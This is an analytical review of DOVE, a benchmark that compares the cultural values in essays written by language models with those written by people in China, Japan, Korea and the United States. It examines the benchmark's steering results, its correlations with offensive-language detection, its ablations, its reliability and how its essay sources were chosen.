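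For the steering test, the researchers told a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to write as a Chinese, Japanese, Korean or American person. A good measure should show a higher score for the named country, a smaller rise for related countries and a fall for distant ones. They count the three East Asian countries as related to one another and the United States as distant from them. In the table, the first three rows give the average percentage change in score under steering, and the last three give correlations, or differences between correlations, as percentages.

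| Test | WVS | GlobalOpinionQA | CDEval | NormAd | NaVAB | DOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, named country | 0.08 | −1.56 | 0.76 | 4.25 | −1.15 | 5.60 |
| Steering, related countries | 0.12 | −2.73 | 0.98 | 3.64 | −2.11 | 2.13 |
| Steering, distant countries | 0.07 | −3.14 | 0.88 | −1.81 | −0.62 | −5.38 |
| Agreement with other methods | −9.76 | −17.95 | −14.40 | −1.57 | 4.43 | 6.00 |
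| Related minus distant | 0.98 | −2.05 | 1.79 | −23.70 | −88.00 | 0.89 |
| Harmful content | 16.20 | −13.05 | 23.56 | 0.90 | −20.77 | 31.56 |

As expected, steering models to write as someone from a given country raised their average DOVE score for that country, but the 5.60 percent gain came almost entirely from China. The Chinese role raised the Chinese score by 20.25 percent, compared with 1.88 percent for Japan and 2.48 percent for Korea under their own roles. The American role lowered the American score by 2.22 percent, making the essays less like American ones. The Chinese role also raised the Korean score by 8.06 percent, more than the Korean role did. The results for distant countries are more convincing, since all three East Asian roles lowered the American score and the American role lowered all three East Asian scores.

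DOVE's results show almost no agreement with those of other methods, with an average correlation of 0.06. This is the best figure in its row only because most of the others are negative. If the other benchmarks are as poor as Lee and colleagues argue, the low correlation is not evidence for or against DOVE.

The next row reports how much more strongly models' scores correlate between related countries than between distant ones. DOVE's difference is 0.89 points, below those of CDEval and the WVS, and all three are too small to mean much. DOVE's difference is small because any two countries' scores correlate highly across the 12 models, at 0.82 to 0.97 in the appendix. The correlation is higher for Japan and the United States (0.94) than for Japan and China (0.82). With ordinary Pearson correlations, the difference is about −0.01 instead of +0.009. Qwen3 14B has the highest score for all four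 countries. DOVE therefore seems to measure mostly how much a model's essays resemble human writing in general, and only slightly which culture they resemble.

NaVAB's score of −88.00 is not a fair comparison because NaVAB covers only China and the United States, and so has no pair of related countries. The score is the correlation between its Chinese and American scores, 0.88, multiplied by −100.

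### Predicting performance on harmful content

Lee and colleagues put the most weight on predictive validity, which is how well a measure predicts something outside itself. They correlated the models' scores with how accurately they detect offensive language in five datasets. DOVE's average correlation of 31.56 percent is nearly twice that of the WVS. The paper reports only the average, but the tables in its appendix contain the figures behind it:

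| Dataset | Language of the comments | Correlation with DOVE |
|---|---|---|
| COLD | Chinese | 0.39 |
| JOLFCC | Japanese | 0.37 |
| KOLD | Korean | 0.33 |
| HateXplain | English | −0.10 |
| D3CODE | English, rated by people in all four countries | 0.59 |

With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and none of the first four correlations does. The Chinese result depends on a single model, GLM-4 9B, which scored 38 on COLD while every other model scored above 60. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.39 to 0.02.

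The D3CODE figure is higher because it pools the four countries, so each model counts four times. Korea has the highest average on both DOVE and D3CODE, and this alone creates a correlation, regardless of which models do better. Within countries, the correlations are −0.55 for China, 0.19 for Japan, 0.52 for Korea and −0.20 for the United States, which average about zero. Using that average instead would reduce DOVE's overall figure to about 20 percent. The other benchmarks' figures would change too, so this does not show which benchmark would rank first.

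Detecting offensive language is also an indirect sign of values. A model needs to understand Korean slang to do well on KOLD, and it can recognize an insult without sharing the values of the people who find it insulting. General language ability could raise both its detection score and its DOVE score. A more direct test would be whether DOVE predicts the advice a model gives Korean and American users about, for example, an aging parent.

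Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. Comparing the essays directly, without a codebook, reduced the average correlation to 5.49 percent. Using the first, unrefined codebook gave 8.98 percent, replacing optimal transport with a simpler similarity measure gave 13.16 percent, and leaving out the redundancy term gave 21.54 percent. It makes sense that the codebook helps, because two essays can differ in style and subject while expressing the same values. But for each of the 12 models, the appendix lists the same score without the codebook as without the redundancy term. The same scores cannot produce both 5.49 and 21.54 percent, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

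### Is it reliable?

The reliability checks use Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when repeated measurements agree on how the models compare. DOVE scored 0.91 across random subsets of topics, 0.99 across repeated runs and 0.98 across prompt templates. These scores are high, but GlobalOpinionQA, CDEval and NaVAB did as well or better on all three.

Alpha can be high even when scores change between templates, because a new template can raise or lower every model's score together. DOVE's scores had a coefficient of variation of 6.17 percent across templates. For a typical Chinese score of 53, this is a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, nearly as large as the standard deviation of 3.6 between the 12 models' Chinese scores. Scores are therefore comparable only when the models wrote from the same prompt.

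The scores also depend on which model does the coding. GLM-4's score for China is 48 when GPT-5.2 does the coding, 29 with gpt-oss-120b and 10 with GPT-5 nano. The average correlation with harmful-content detection stays between 28 and 32 percent, but the ranking of the models changes. With gpt-oss-120b as the coder, Gemma 3 12B replaces Qwen3 14B as the best match for Japan and the United States.

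Three native Korean speakers with a background in psychology checked GPT-5.2's coding of 50 texts in Korean and English. They judged 90.6 percent of its value sentences appropriate. In 80 percent of the texts, GPT-5.2 had found all the core values that the annotators identified. Nobody made the same check on Chinese or Japanese texts, which account for 43 percent of the human essays.

### Whose essays?

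People who publish essays online are not a representative sample of their country's population, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The kinds of writing also differ by country. The Korean sources include petitions, the Chinese sources include school-style essays, and the American sources include posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. An apparent difference in values between countries can therefore come from the kind of writing collected.

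This may explain why all 12 models, including the American ones, score highest for Korea and nine of them score lowest for the United States, even though most survey-based tests place models closer to Western publics. When Lee and colleagues used only 164 of the topics, nine of the 12 models scored highest for China. A country's score therefore seems to depend heavily on which essays represent it, and it would be unwise to conclude that language models have Korean values. The paper does not report the distance between the Korean and American essays, which would be a useful comparison.

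Recruiting writers would solve part of the problem. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on DOVE, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They screened them for their ties to the culture and sought a spread of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. On a questionnaire about Schwartz's basic values, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the cultures themselves differed (0.354). If the bloggers in DOVE are mostly young, their age could matter almost as much as their nationality.

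Recruited writers may now use AI. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people in 14 countries to write the moral of a story in their own words, and discarded about 12 percent of the texts because they were too similar to AI output. Text from the web can also be written with AI. Including such text in the human sample would make models look closer to people than they are.

### What a model raises unprompted

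Despite these weaknesses, essays contain information that short answers don't. One DOVE topic is how parents should manage their children's use of computers. GPT-5.2 coded an essay by Llama 4 Maverick as 80 percent "Child Digital Safety", 10 percent "Mindful Digital Self-Control" and 10 percent "Responsible Parenting". It coded a Chinese author's essay as 36 percent "Child Digital Safety" and 27 percent "Child Autonomy", with smaller shares for mutual respect, curiosity and encouragement. The author opens by urging parents to trust their children and let them make mistakes.

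Llama would almost certainly agree if a survey asked whether parents should respect a child's autonomy. The survey would then show no difference between the two, even though a parent who asked Llama for advice might read only about rules and risks. One pair of essays is weak evidence about China or Llama, but comparing essays on 824 topics can show which values a model habitually leaves out.

The results from Wu and Piper suggest that models leave out many values. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that resembled the human ones, and readers preferred them, but the models' morals varied less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values. The human differences between languages were small too. Two people's morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 when they wrote in different languages and only 0.011 higher when they wrote in the same one, a difference that just missed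 statistical significance. Any method that looks for culture in free text therefore has to detect a small effect among large differences between individuals.

Written reasons can also show differences between people who would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. In the study by Yao and colleagues, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned with accurate, verifiable information, and the second with public safety and social order.

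Essays are less useful for showing which of two conflicting values their author would put first. DOVE does not try to record this, since it instructs GPT-5.2 not to describe one value as ranking above another. An essay that praises both family harmony and personal freedom gets both codes, even if its author would clearly give up one for the other. Such priorities are hard to infer from text in any case. Yao and colleagues had participants rank the values relevant to a situation before writing a response to it. A judge model found that 95.3 percent of the responses were consistent with the chosen values, but only 34.9 percent clearly reflected their order.
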